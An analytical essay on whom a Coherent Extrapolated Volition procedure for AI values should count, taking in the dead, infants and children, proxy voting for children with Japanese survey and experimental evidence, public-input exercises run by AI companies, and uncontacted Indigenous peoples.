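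Bengtson (2020), in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle*, argues for giving the dead actual political representation. If everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and decisions can affect people's interests after they die, then the dead should have a say. The argument doesn't depend entirely on Feinberg being right about harm, because Bengtson thinks affecting someone's legal position is enough. The US patent office granted Steve Jobs 141 patents after his death, so on this view he should have a say about patent law. That seems a weak basis for a vote, since companies hold patents too and few people think they should vote on patent law.

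Bengtson suggests several ways to give the dead a say. A person could write in her will how she would vote and which issues she cared about most, and a trustee could cast votes for her. Alternatively, a third of the legislators could delay a bill, or demand a referendum on it, if it seriously conflicted with what dead people were known to want. Unlike future generations, the dead have had the chance to tell us their views.

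Saunders holds that democracy is only for those who can provide an input. Bengtson points out that someone can post a ballot and die a week before the election. On Saunders's view, then, some dead adults have a better claim to a say than any living baby, since babies can't provide an input at all. This is the opposite of Yudkowsky's ranking.

Bengtson rejects the all-affected principle and instead ties democracy to social relations between equals. On his view, the dead have no claim to a vote because they no longer take part in such relations. This supports Yudkowsky's ranking, at least for infants.

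Mulgan addresses his argument to liberals, who hold that the state should stay neutral between religious and metaphysical beliefs. People disagree about what happens after death, and a state that gives votes only to the living disregards the possibility that the dead still have a legitimate interest in what it does. Since his ten-vote system shows that the dead could have votes, he thinks liberals who prefer to give votes only to the living have to explain how that is neutral.

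The builders of CEV would face the same challenge, but unlike a state, they could answer that extrapolated people know more than we do. If the dead live on somewhere and care what happens here, the extrapolated living might find that out and include them. Leaving the question to a later round is more reasonable for the dead than for infants, because nobody disputes that infants exist and have interests.

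In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson takes it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces during their lives. The dead, he says, have neither powers nor rights over it. To work out how long one generation can bind the next, he uses French mortality tables to calculate that half the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounds this to 19 years and concludes that every debt, law and constitution ought to expire after that.

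This would keep Szilard out of the base, but it would also rule out most value-setting procedures. If the dead have no right to bind the living, today's adults have no right to fix aims for people who will live in 2300, when everyone now alive may be dead. Yudkowsky can point out that CEV's first round may choose a replacement that later generations can change. Jefferson considered a similar answer about laws and rejected it. He thought the power to repeal a law was no substitute for an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation would prevent people from using it.

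Jefferson's principle also helps children less than it sounds. His model society has 617,703 people, but he counts a generation's consent by only the 348,417 who are over 21. The other 44% are alive, so the earth presumably belongs to them too, but they have no say until they turn 21.

Madison replied that the earth belongs to the living only in its natural state. The dead cleared the fields and built the harbours, and he thought that people who benefit from these improvements are obliged in return to use them as the dead wanted. The same could be true of the science behind an AI. But this obligation is limited to what the dead contributed, so it would give Szilard and Good a far larger claim than the shepherd.

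American law doesn't consistently take either man's side. Lam points out that the dead have no votes but control trillions of dollars. A man can leave his wife money on condition that she smokes at least five cigarettes a day. Donors have left money for a park that only white people could use. The railway and timber baron Wellington Burt made his heirs wait 91 years for his fortune. Lam thinks such rights after death are unjustified, and that the reasons for denying the dead political power apply equally to their wealth.

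One of Lam's reasons is that the dead are always badly informed, because they can't learn about anything that happened after they died. CEV would largely remove this objection because the AI supplies the missing knowledge. The donor of the whites-only park might well not have wanted that restriction if he had known more and thought longer. CEV would not remove Lam's other worry, that votes for the dead dilute the power of the living.

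How serious the dilution is depends on how well extrapolation works. Yudkowsky wants a procedure that even the ancient Greeks could have used safely. He says that if they had programmed their own values into an AI, it would have aimed at glorious deaths in battle, and CEV is supposed to prevent that. If it works that well, extrapolating from ancient Greeks and from people today should give similar answers, and including the dead would change little. If it doesn't, including them could give control of the future to people whose values the living find appalling. The living have little to gain from including the dead and possibly a lot to lose, so they have little reason to do it unless the dead are owed a say for their own sake.

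### How many dead people there are

PRB estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, of whom 7.96 billion, or 6.8%, were alive that year. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* uses a newer world population figure of 8.2 billion, which makes the living about 7% of the total. If everyone who has ever lived had equal weight, the dead would together have about 13 times as much weight as the living.

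The total number of people who have ever lived is very uncertain. Scientific American gets about 93 billion by assuming that humanity began 50,000 years ago rather than about 200,000. A simpler method, which a German teacher's pupils devised for a school project, gives more than 140 billion from the same data. The living would be a small minority either way, at about 9% of the lower figure or 6% of the higher one.

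A very large number of the dead were children. PRB estimates that life expectancy at birth averaged only about ten years for most of human history. Suppose that those who died in childhood lived for two years on average and everyone else lived to forty. For the average to be ten, 79% would have to die in childhood, because 0.79 × 2 + 0.21 × 40 is about 10.

Other evidence suggests a lower share. In 2013 Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson collected death rates from hunter-gatherer and historical societies, and found that about a quarter of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before puberty. Even if only half of the 109 billion dead were children, that is more than 50 billion children, over six times the number of people alive today.

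Including everyone who has ever lived in the base would make the problem of infants much worse, although it would avoid having to decide which silent people to include. The AI can at least study a living infant's brain and see who is bringing her up. For a baby who died in the Stone Age, it would have no brain, letters or adult life to go on, and there may have been tens of billions of such babies. It could only give each of them the wishes of an average human being, and these invented wishes would outweigh those of everyone alive.

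Leaving out people who died as children would not raise the living's share of the count much. If 55 billion of the dead were adults and about 6 billion living people are over 15, the living would still be only a tenth of all adults who have ever lived. Starting the count at a later date would raise their share more. PRB's figures imply that about 14.2 billion people have been alive at some time since 1900, and that 56% of them were still alive in 2022. Starting in 1950 gives 11.6 billion people, 69% of whom were still alive.

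A base that included the recent dead would therefore leave the living in the majority. It would also include most of the dead whom an AI could know much about, and far fewer infants. But neither 1950 nor 1900 has any special importance. A woman who died in 1949 would have as much reason to complain as Szilard, and the boundary would no longer be simple.

### Killing people to change the base

Including only living people in the base also creates a bad incentive. Hubinger worries that anyone could manipulate it by prolonging the lives of people whose values they like and letting others die. A more ruthless group could kill its opponents, since each death would give everyone left in the base a slightly larger share.

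The gain from a single murder would be negligible. A faction that makes up 10% of a world population of 8.2 billion would have to kill about 750 million people outside the faction to raise its share to 11%. Anyone able to do that could presumably seize the AI project instead. The incentive to kill would be much stronger if the first round included only a small group. Killing one person in a group of a thousand would change the result about as much as killing eight million people if everyone alive were included.

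One person who replied to Hubinger pointed out that evil people already have plenty of reasons to start wars and commit murder. They also suggested counting everyone alive at one exact moment. That might be necessary anyway, because the AI may never reach an answer if it has to start again whenever someone is born or dies.

A fixed date helps only if people who die after it stay in the base. If the AI dropped them, someone could still gain by killing them. So protecting the living requires counting some of the dead, and the AI will need enough evidence about those people to count them.

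Second, the date must already have passed when the builders announce it, so that nobody can change who was alive on it. If they announced in January that they would count everyone alive on 1 December, someone could murder people before then to keep them from being counted. A faction could also have more children by then to increase its numbers.

A date in the past excludes the youngest children. PRB's projections imply about 135 million births and 63 million deaths a year. If the procedure took place ten years after the date, the base would include roughly 600 million people who had since died and leave out about 1.3 billion children under ten, who, unlike the dead, would have to live with the result. The builders could add everyone born since the date, but this would restore the reward for having more children. That seems a minor drawback, because the reward is slight and having a child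 is not a crime.

Suppose the fixed date is 1 January, and Rosa and Tom are in neighbouring hospital beds on New Year's Eve. Rosa dies at eleven that night and Tom dies at one in the morning, so only Tom is in the base. Yet neither of them will see the future, both had about the same influence while they were alive, and the AI could learn as much about one as about the other. If someone had murdered Rosa to keep her out of the base, using a fixed date would have given the murderer what they wanted.

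The builders could make exceptions for people like Rosa. They might include everyone who died within a year of the date, but someone else would have died a day too early. They could reduce a person's weight gradually with the time since their death, so that no single day mattered much. This would be fairer to Rosa, but people would have to agree on how fast the weight should fall while knowing which of their friends and enemies had died recently. Or they could include every victim of murder, but they would then argue about whether to include soldiers, famine victims and people who died because they couldn't afford a doctor.

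Counting everyone who has ever lived would solve the problem completely. Nobody could remove a person from the count by killing them, and Rosa would count as much as Tom. But they would be two of more than a hundred billion people, most of whom the AI would have to invent.

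## Young children

Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, gives the United Nations' estimates for 2024. Of 8.16 billion people, 647 million (7.9%) were under five and 2.41 billion (29.6%) were under 18.

Uncontacted peoples and cryonics patients together make up far less than one person in ten thousand, so including them could hardly change what humanity as a whole decides, though it may matter a great deal to them. Including children could change the outcome. Suppose adults' extrapolated wishes split 55 to 45 in favour of some rule, while those of people under 18 split 35 to 65. Adults alone would adopt the rule, but if everyone counted, it would get only 49%. If only the under-fives split 35 to 65 and everyone else split 55 to 45, the rule would still pass, with about 53%.

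Children could also change the result by having no definite wishes. If the AI acted only when 75% of the base agreed, and nobody under 18 had a clear view, it could never act, because adults are just over 70% of humanity. If it instead needed agreement from 75% of those with a clear view, these children wouldn't prevent it from acting. Yudkowsky sets no threshold, but in his account agreement grows as more people "actively agree" and shrinks as more "actively disagree", and a baby with no view presumably does neither.

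Most people under 18 have views. A 16-year-old's views need hardly more extrapolation than a 19-year-old's, and even a six-year-old has some views the AI can start from. The serious difficulty is with children under five, especially babies.

### What a baby would want if she knew more

Yudkowsky discusses infants in his 2004 essay when explaining why the AI shouldn't simply grant each individual's own wish, which is a separate question from whether infants should count. He argues that some people's wishes, extrapolated separately, might not lead to anything others would call good for them. His examples are infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease, who might lack the "moral and social complexity" to want what the rest of us would consider a rescue.

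In a baby's case the result might be the "super-infant" described earlier, since nothing in a six-month-old's own mind aims at growing up.

Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as approximating what would happen if someone put new knowledge into your mind, had you think for a year, and then looked at your opinions after you had grown up for fifty years. An adult could go through all of this, but a six-month-old lacks the concepts to understand a fact about superintelligence, and a year of thinking with the same mind would get her no closer to understanding one. Only growing up would give her opinions about the far future, and it would do so because her brain matured and other people taught her things, not because she had wished to change.

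The rest of the CEV formula doesn't help much either, because a baby has no picture of the person she wishes she were and no preference about how an AI should extrapolate her wishes.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the moral answer is obvious. He imagines that people in the thirty-second century might let super-infants go their own way, since far stranger minds would exist by then. Or they might decide which kinds of mind are fit to choose their own path and require every other mind to grow into one of those first, so a six-year-old would have to become an 18-year-old before deciding where to go next. He himself thinks that diverting infants from becoming human is "following philosophy off a cliff". He prefers a collective procedure partly because the majority could still overrule him on this, whereas granting each individual's wish would settle the matter before anyone considered it.

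That is a good answer to what should happen to babies, but it doesn't settle what the AI should put into the extrapolation base on a baby's behalf. If the AI puts in the super-infant's wishes, everyone else will presumably outvote her, since children under one are less than 2% of humanity, and she will have no real say. If it puts in the wishes of the adult she would become, others have already decided for her that she should grow up, though hardly anyone would object to that decision.

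One could reply that extrapolating babies through normal growth imposes less on them than it seems to. Six-month-olds look for faces, copy expressions and babble back at people who talk to them. They don't do these things in order to grow up, but this is how they learn a language and come to care what other people think. At that age there is no sharp line between a baby's mind and the process that is building it, so an AI that left out the process would arguably be extrapolating only part of the baby. This seems right, and it is a decent reason to include normal growth, but it doesn't settle which way of growing up the AI should assume.

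### One baby, many possible adults

Mina, an imaginary baby, was born last week in a small, devout farming community. Her parents will probably bring her up there. If they died, an aunt in the city would take her, and Mina might become an engineer who never prays. With a different teacher at the village school, she might stay in the village but stop believing. Depending on how she grew up, Mina would want quite different things from the far future.

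What Mina will come to want depends mostly on choices other people will make for her. Fred's future is open too, as other adults' futures are, but much of what he will come to want depends on his own choices, starting from beliefs he already has.

The natural solution is to use the upbringing she will most likely get. This again gives her parents some influence through her, and groups with many children and strict schools would gain the most. Suppose communities like Mina's contain 10% of the world's adults and 20% of its children. If the AI predicts that all the children will keep their parents' outlook, the outlook's share of the base rises from 10% to about 13%. If it predicts that only 60% of them will, and that nobody else adopts the outlook, the share is 10.6%.

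Extrapolating Mina is also circular. Her upbringing depends on what the procedure decides, because a superintelligent AI might change schools, farming and how long people live. The AI would therefore need the procedure's result to extrapolate her, even though her extrapolation is one of the inputs to that result. Yudkowsky noted the general problem in 2004: CEV's output will shape the future that CEV has to predict. He was still thinking about how to order the steps so that the calculation doesn't go on forever. The problem might make little difference for a man of seventy, but for a baby it affects nearly everything the AI is trying to predict.

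The AI could avoid the circularity by predicting how Mina would turn out if nobody ran the procedure. But then it would be extrapolating from a person shaped by whatever schooling and poverty she would otherwise face, and the extrapolation might not repair the damage.

Another possibility is to average over many possible adults instead of looking for a single one. The AI might model a thousand upbringings and find that 600 of the resulting Minas want some rule and 400 don't. Mina would then count as six-tenths of a vote for the rule and four-tenths against. This avoids having to decide which Mina is the real one, but somebody still has to choose the thousand upbringings. If the AI weights them by how likely they are, the parents' influence comes back. If it weights them equally, it has to decide how many should be in cults, palaces and orphanages.

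Averaging also loses information. If 500 Minas would fight for something and 500 would fight against it, the average is indifference, though none of them is indifferent. In Yudkowsky's terms, her wishes have a lot of spread, so she would have the least influence on the questions that people care about most.

A more cautious approach uses only what the possible Minas have in common. Nearly all of them would want to have been healthy, to have learned to read, and not to have been beaten. These wishes are easy to predict and would be the same under almost any choice of upbringings. But most adults already want these things for children, so adding children to the base might change very little. The possible Minas don't agree on whether one religion should have a permanent place in society, so this approach would leave her out of that decision.

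Extrapolating babies works better for finding objections, since in CEV uncertainty weakens a warning much less than it weakens a request. If 300 of the thousand Minas would be horrified to find that a religion had become permanent before they could speak, the AI could count that as a warning without knowing which Mina would exist, even though the other 700 wouldn't mind. Yudkowsky also says that where the future course of humankind is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. Extrapolated babies would mostly give it reasons to wait. That might delay good ideas as well as bad ones, but a newborn's possible futures probably can't justify more than that.

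### Her interests instead of her wishes

The designers could also ask what would be good for a baby rather than what she wants. This is the best-interests standard, which judges use when separated parents fight over custody. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) makes a child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. It also gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them and to have them given weight according to her age and maturity.

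The standard is attractive because a trustee for Mina can say that she needs food and schooling without guessing whether she will be a farmer or an engineer. It is harder to apply when people disagree about what is good for her. Her parents think that losing her faith would be the worst thing that could happen to her, while her aunt thinks that attending the village school would be. To settle this, a trustee would need a theory of what makes a life go well, and CEV was meant to work without the programmers having to supply one.

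Joel Feinberg argued in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that some rights belong to a child before she can use them, such as the right to choose her own religion, work or spouse. Adults hold these rights in trust for her and can violate them long before she is old enough to notice. One of his cases was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Feinberg worried that schooling which prepares a child for only one way of life closes off the others.

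He also saw the problem that Mina's case raises. Parents can't decide how to raise a child by consulting the adult she will become, because that adult's values depend on how they raise her. He proposed starting from the temperament and talents the child already shows, and letting her take a growing part in shaping herself. An AI would find little evidence of temperament or talents in a newborn, but a good deal in a six-year-old.

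Critics such as the philosopher Claudia Mills object that no upbringing can keep every option open. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day can't spend those hours on gymnastics, and a child whose parents teach her about every religion as an outsider doesn't grow up as a member of any. So a trustee could demand only that adults not permanently close off the important options.

Even that modest demand conflicts with a value-setting procedure, whose purpose is to fix values permanently. A trustee who took Mina's open future seriously would care more about whether the result was permanent than about adding a guess at her wishes to billions of others. The trustee would ask for a second round in about twenty years, when every baby now alive would be an adult and could speak for herself. Jefferson wanted all laws to expire after a similar period, 19 years. If the builders agreed to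 a second round, leaving Mina's wishes out of the first would matter much less, though she would still grow up under its decisions.

The AI could phase out these remedies as Mina grows up. When she is six months old, it would have to rely almost entirely on her interests and on what her possible adult selves would object to. By age six she would have wishes worth extrapolating, and by 16 the AI could treat her more or less as it treats anyone else.

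### Votes for children

Democracies can't extrapolate anyone's values, so the question for a democracy is whether children should vote and, if children are too young, whether somebody should vote for them.

The philosopher Francis Schrag raised the question in the 1970s and returned to it in 2004. In *Give Young Adults the Vote*, the Harvard law professor Stephanopoulos (2025) quotes Schrag's later argument that if a group with "distinctive preferences" loses the vote, other people are more likely to ignore those preferences. This argument is about consequences, and it holds only if children want something different from what adults want. Stephanopoulos accepts this condition and says that if children had the same spread of political opinions as adults, letting them vote would probably not change what governments do.

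Claudio López-Guerra argues from fairness instead. In *Democracy and disenfranchisement* (2014), he holds that a blanket exclusion of minors can't be justified, because many of them have the minimum moral and mental capacity that voting requires. He says nobody has evidence for the common claim that children would vote at random or do what their parents told them, and that the way to get evidence is to let them vote. Because his argument depends on that minimum capacity, it might cover a bright nine-year-old but doesn't cover Mina.

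The philosopher John Wall thinks that arguing that children should vote because they are as competent as adults still reserves voting for the competent, and makes babies more marginal than before. In *Proxy-Claim Voting*, he proposes that everyone have a vote from birth, which their closest guardian casts until they claim it themselves. They can claim it at any age and without a test, because Wall considers wanting to vote enough evidence that a person is able to. The same rule would cover adults with dementia or severe cognitive impairments, who he estimates make up around 10% of all adults.

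Wall's rule would be easy to adapt to CEV. The AI could rely on a guardian's judgement for a baby and switch to the child's own extrapolated wishes as soon as she wanted that. But elections recur, so a girl who doesn't claim her vote at five can claim it at seven and use it in the next one. If CEV is run only once, a child who is two at the time will have no later chance to replace her guardian's judgement with her own wishes.

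The demographer Paul Demeny proposed the best-known scheme for parents' votes in 1986, when writing about countries with low birth rates. He suggested letting parents who have custody "exercise the children's voting rights until they come of age", and hoped this would make governments in ageing societies pay more attention to families. French-ruled Tunisia and Morocco had a somewhat similar scheme between the world wars, which gave a second vote to fathers of four or more children, according to *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* (2023), a Japanese study. The German parliament has debated Demeny voting and Hungary considered it for a new constitution, but neither adopted it.

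Other supporters start from the child's rights. Pantell (2009), in *Improving Public Policy for Children*, describes the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs's call for "genuine universal suffrage", under which children would have the vote from their first day of life and their parents would cast it for them. The American law professors Joshua Kleinfeld and Stephen Sachs also want parents to vote for children who are too young to do so themselves. They write on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that they don't want children to vote from birth, since eight-year-olds can't judge how to vote in their own interests.

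Campaigners have also taken the cause to court. The Children's Voting Colloquium, a network that wants to abolish minimum voting ages, lists German lawsuits from the 1990s, a Canadian case from 2021 and a Californian one from 2023, along with a bill in Massachusetts.

The standard objection to letting parents cast proxy votes for their children is that it in effect gives parents extra votes. A mother of three would have four ballots and her childless neighbour one, and nobody could stop her from using all four in her own interest. Molly Kingsley replied in The Critic in 2024 that the principle is "one vote per citizen". On this view, the three additional votes belong to the children, and their mother only casts them.

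The reply is fair about who owns the vote. But an adult in hospital who votes by proxy usually chooses the proxy, tells him how to vote and can complain if he does something else. A baby can do none of this. If the mother casts the baby's vote the same way as her own, it makes no practical difference which of them owns it. She isn't necessarily cheating, since she may sincerely believe that one party is best for the whole family. Whether the objection is right depends on how people use votes that they hold for somebody else.

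Stephanopoulos expects American parents to use their children's votes badly, though not dishonestly. He cites Pew Research Center surveys in which teenagers aged 13 to 17 and adults answered the same questions. Seventy per cent of the teenagers wanted government to do more to solve problems, and their answers were generally close to those of young adults. Their parents' generation was more conservative. He would therefore give children's votes to the youngest adults in each neighbourhood. If 150 children and 100 people aged 18 to 29 live there, each of the 100 would cast 2.5 votes. He says he wants votes to match children's wishes more closely, and that the scheme would sometimes have helped Republicans in the past.

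The scheme makes sense for a 15-year-old, whose opinions Pew can survey. It is harder to see what it would match for a newborn, who has no opinion of government. For babies, the proposal replaces one group's guess with another's, and a 20-year-old stranger may know less about what a baby needs than the baby's mother does.

### How people use a vote they hold for someone else

No country has tried full Demeny voting, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and laboratory games, nearly all of them Japanese.

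In *Intergenerational Voter Preference Survey*, Aoki and Vaithianathan (2012) questioned 1,027 parents of children under 20 and about 1,030 other adults. They asked the parents which policy mattered most to them and which mattered most for their youngest child. Only 8% chose education for themselves, but 30% chose it for the child. The share choosing employment fell from 26% for themselves to 15% for the child, and the share choosing pensions fell from 15% to 4%. So the parents recognized that their children's interests differed from their own.

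Their votes followed this less closely. Many parents said they would use a second ballot to choose a different party for the child, including about a quarter of those who backed the Democratic Party of Japan for themselves. This counts against Stephanopoulos's simple assumption, made for the United States, that parents' extra votes would mirror their own. But the party that gained from the switching had no particular connection with education. Aoki and Vaithianathan suspect that some parents used the two votes to support a mix of parties that suited them better than any single one. The share of parents who supported no party also fell from 61% to 40% when they imagined having a second vote.

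A later survey, reported in Aoki, Uwasu and Saijo's *Preferences of Voters and Young People for Political Parties, Policies, Demeny Voting* (2013), questioned 3,090 people two days before Japan's general election of December 2012, including 1,030 who were 16 to 19 and too young to vote. The teenagers' views on child allowances and school budgets were close to those of parents with children under 20. But only 18% of 16- and 17-year-olds wanted to end the use of nuclear power, against 27% of those parents and 32% of people whose children had all grown up. Parents would apparently have represented teenagers well on questions about childhood but less well on questions about the country's future, which are closer to what a value-setting procedure has to decide.

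The 16- and 17-year-olds were also the group most willing to let parents vote for children. Forty-five per cent didn't oppose the idea, compared with 36% of the parents who would have gained votes and 21% of people with only grown children. The parents in this survey weren't necessarily these teenagers' own, and both surveys used volunteers from an internet panel. Respondents were also only saying what they would do, so they could answer generously without giving anything up.

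Experiments with real money are a harder test. *Hearing the voice of future generations* (Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo, 2015) reports one in which 111 students played in groups of three. Two players stood for the present generation, and the third, who had no vote, stood for the future. The two voters chose among three ways to pay the group. One gave each voter 700 yen and the third player 300, another gave everyone 500, and the last gave each voter 300 and the third player 700. About half the students played for double these amounts. The voters first cast one ballot each. Then one voter in each group received a second ballot and was asked, but not required, to use it for the third player.

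Of the 37 people who got a second ballot, 30 had voted selfishly the first time. Sixteen of those 30 now cast both ballots for the selfish option, and the other 14 cast at least one for an option that was better for the third player. Men cast both ballots for the selfish option more often than women did (12 of 21 men, compared with 4 of 16 women).

Eighteen of the people who still had only one ballot had voted generously in the first round. Surprisingly, 10 of them switched to the selfish option once they knew that the other voter held a ballot for the third player. Overall, the extra ballots did not significantly change how often people voted for the selfish option.

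This matters for the earlier example in which children's concerns got 44% of the influence because adults' goodwill was added to the children's own share. Many of the students seem to have withdrawn their goodwill once the third player had a representative. Kamijo and colleagues couldn't tell whether these students thought the third player's interests were now someone else's job or resented having fewer votes.

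Students with no children voting for a stranger are a poor model of parents, so *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* repeated the game with 54 visitors to a university festival. Where possible, parents of children under the voting age received the second ballots, and younger participants played the future generation. The selfish option paid each voter 1,400 yen and the third player 600, as in the students' games with doubled amounts.

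Thirteen of the 18 proxy ballots went to the equal or the generous option, and five went to the selfish one. All five were cast by people who had also voted selfishly on their own ballots, and none by the nine who had voted fairly. Some single-ballot voters again became more selfish, but the selfish option's share of the vote fell from 53% to 48%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Everyone in these games voted under the ordinary rule first, so people might have become more selfish just because they were voting a second time. The festival results make that less likely, because 17 of the 18 people with two ballots voted exactly as before on their own ballot, and nearly all the increase in selfishness came from people without a proxy.

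At any given age, parents in this experiment were less likely than non-parents to vote for the fair options. But the comparison depends on only a few people, and the parents were voting for a stranger rather than their own child, so it is weak evidence of how Mina's mother would vote for Mina. In a somewhat closer internet experiment described in the same article, 2,000 parents were asked how much to donate to organisations working for a better future. Half of them, whose children were under voting age, could enter a second amount on their children's behalf, and this group ended up giving less.

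Most people who hold a vote for someone else don't use it for their own benefit, but a sizeable minority do, and those who are selfish with their own vote are the most likely to. This favours a proxy whose only job is to represent the child over a parent who has a personal interest in the result. CEV might do better than either, because it would remove selfishness from people who wish they were less selfish. It would help less with parents who have no selfish motive but are wrong about what their child will want.

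### Who has been asked about the values of AI

AI companies have begun asking the public what values their systems should have, on a far smaller scale than CEV. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, on an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic chose about 1,000 Americans to be representative of the country's adults by age, sex, income and region, so nobody under 18 took part. The participants proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI's collective alignment project, which also wasn't designed to include children, asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge how its models should answer questions on which people's values differ.

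Online surveys normally set a minimum age of 18, since younger people generally need a parent's consent. This limit matters little while companies can run another survey next year, but it would matter much more if people came to treat the answers of a thousand adults as what humanity wants.

Children can take part when organisers make the effort. In February 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and its partners brought together about 150 children aged 8 to 18 for a Children's AI Summit in London. The organisers published the children's views in a manifesto on the future of AI, around the time of that month's government summit in Paris. The children were volunteers from one country and their views did not set any model's values, but the organisers could learn what they thought by asking them, without extrapolating. By the UN figures that Liu gives, lowering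 the minimum age from 18 to ten would make another 1.1 billion people eligible for exercises like these.

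## Uncontacted peoples

Unlike babies, uncontacted peoples may already have refused contact with the people who want to consult them.

The word "uncontacted" is slightly misleading. In *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), the campaigning charity Survival International applies it to Indigenous peoples who avoid outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them. Most know that outsiders exist, and many have heard chainsaws. Many have metal tools that they traded for, took or found on a beach, and some raid nearby villages or shout warnings from a distance. Yudkowsky calls them tribes who have never heard of AI, which is surely true.

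### How many there are

The charity Survival International counts at least 196 peoples and groups in ten countries, including 124 in Brazil, 28 in Peru and 18 in Colombia. Eight are in India, Indonesia and West Papua, and nearly all the rest are in the Amazon. Less certain reports from other countries could bring the total to 225. In 2000 the charity estimated at least 70, and it attributes the increase to better evidence.

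Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, report at least 50 isolated groups in lowland South America, where Survival now counts at least 188. Because both figures are minimums, they don't contradict each other. Sometimes the only evidence of a group is a footprint or an abandoned garden, so the total depends on how much of this evidence a researcher accepts.

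The number of uncontacted peoples also depends on what counts as one group. Brazil counts eight separate groups of uncontacted Yanomami, while Survival counts those in Venezuela as one group, although there may be five. Survival follows each country's own practice and says that a consistent count would exceed 196.

The number of individuals is even less certain. The largest uncontacted people Survival knows of, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has about 750 members, so 196 groups of that size would total 147,000 people, but the true figure is probably far lower. Walker and colleagues studied satellite images of eight isolated groups and estimated that one had about 400 people and each of the others fewer than 120. If the average is around 50, there are roughly 10,000 uncontacted people in the world, or one person in 800,000.

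Survival warns that more than 90 of the groups could disappear within ten years if loggers, miners and others keep invading their land. Daniel Aristizabal, the secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, said in Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) that he didn't have enough information to endorse that figure, but he agreed that the situation was at a tipping point. If Survival is right, staying alive until someone draws up the extrapolation base matters more to these groups than being included in it.

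### What contact does

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. On average, an epidemic killed a quarter of the population within a year, but the rate varied from under 1% to 97%. Measles, influenza and malaria made up three quarters of the cases. The median epidemic killed 32 people in a society of 180.

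Survival's figure sounds much worse, with three quarters of the peoples who survived contact in the Brazilian Amazon losing over 80% of their population. The two figures are compatible because epidemics come back, on average about every seven years. Six epidemics that each kill a quarter of a people leave only 18% alive, ignoring births. A population can also fall faster. The Nambikwara of Brazil lost 90% of theirs in eight years, according to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*.

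Researchers disagree about whether these deaths are still unavoidable. The 2015 study found that death rates fell steadily over the twentieth century, and its model predicts a death rate of 10% for a first contact in 2015. The four epidemics it records after 2000 each had a death rate below 5%, though two were hepatitis, which seldom kills many people. Kim Hill, who co-wrote the study, was present soon after several first contacts and thinks constant medical care and extra food can bring deaths close to zero. In one band of 25 Ache in Paraguay, only one person died.

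But the care has to last. Missionaries looked after the newly contacted Yora in Peru for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within weeks. According to Survival, the Brazilian official Sydney Possuelo prepared for contact with the Arara in 1981 by bringing doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter. He was determined to prevent any deaths, but people still died.

Contact need not be catastrophic, but making it safe takes a skilled team that stays in a remote forest for years, and governments have rarely managed that. A superintelligent AI might manage it easily, which would remove one of the best reasons for staying isolated.

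### Isolation as a refusal

States normally have to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that affect their land, but consulting an isolated people would break its isolation. Guidelines from the UN human rights office in 2012 therefore treat the decision to stay isolated as a way of exercising self-determination. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights added in 2013 that the main evidence on whether such a people consents to outsiders on its land is that it drives them away and keeps to itself. Survival likewise holds that a people that has no contact with outsiders has not given consent.

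The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave the first international judgment on uncontacted peoples in *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane Vs. Ecuador* (2024). The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in an oil-rich part of the Ecuadorian Amazon. In 1999 Ecuador declared an "intangible zone" there, permanently closed to extraction, and gave officials 120 days to draw its boundary, but they took until 2007. The Court's press release, *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025), describes an oil company that wanted to prospect in a field with signs of isolated people, arguing that the field lay outside the zone.

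There were also three attacks on isolated people, in 2003, 2006 and 2013. In the last, the attackers took two sisters, aged about six and two, and gave them to families of the Waorani, a neighbouring people. Officials allowed the girls to be separated and at first left them with the people who had attacked their family.

Ecuador objected that the lawyers in the case had no authority from the people they claimed to represent. The Court found the objection more than eight months late and also unfounded. Nobody could get a signed authorisation without making contact, so requiring one would shut isolated peoples out of the courts. The Court accepted Ecuador's national Indigenous confederation and a citizens' movement as representatives. It also counted as victims any other isolated peoples in the area, although nobody knows what they call themselves.

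The Court decided that a state can't be required to consult an isolated people, because doing so is impossible. Instead, whenever a decision might affect them, the state must take account of their choice to stay isolated, protect them before harm occurs, and keep its measures proportionate. The Court added that respecting their isolation doesn't mean abandoning them to their fate.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Ecuador had violated the peoples' rights, including those to property, self-determination and life. Judge Hernández López (2024), in *Voto parcialmente disidente de Jueza Nancy Hernández López*, dissented from part of the judgment, including the finding on health, food and housing. The Court notified the parties in March 2025. Mongabay's *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities, human rights court rules* (2025) reports that the Court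 ordered Ecuador to pay compensation, train officials, set up a system to detect intruders and enlarge the zone to suit the peoples' nomadic life. The Court's press release, however, describes a mechanism for confirming whether the zone needs to grow. Inside Climate News' *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples' Rights Strikes at Oil Industry* adds that any new or renewed oil operations must not affect isolated peoples. The Court lists the investigation of the 2003 and 2006 killings among the measures that Ecuador has still to carry out.

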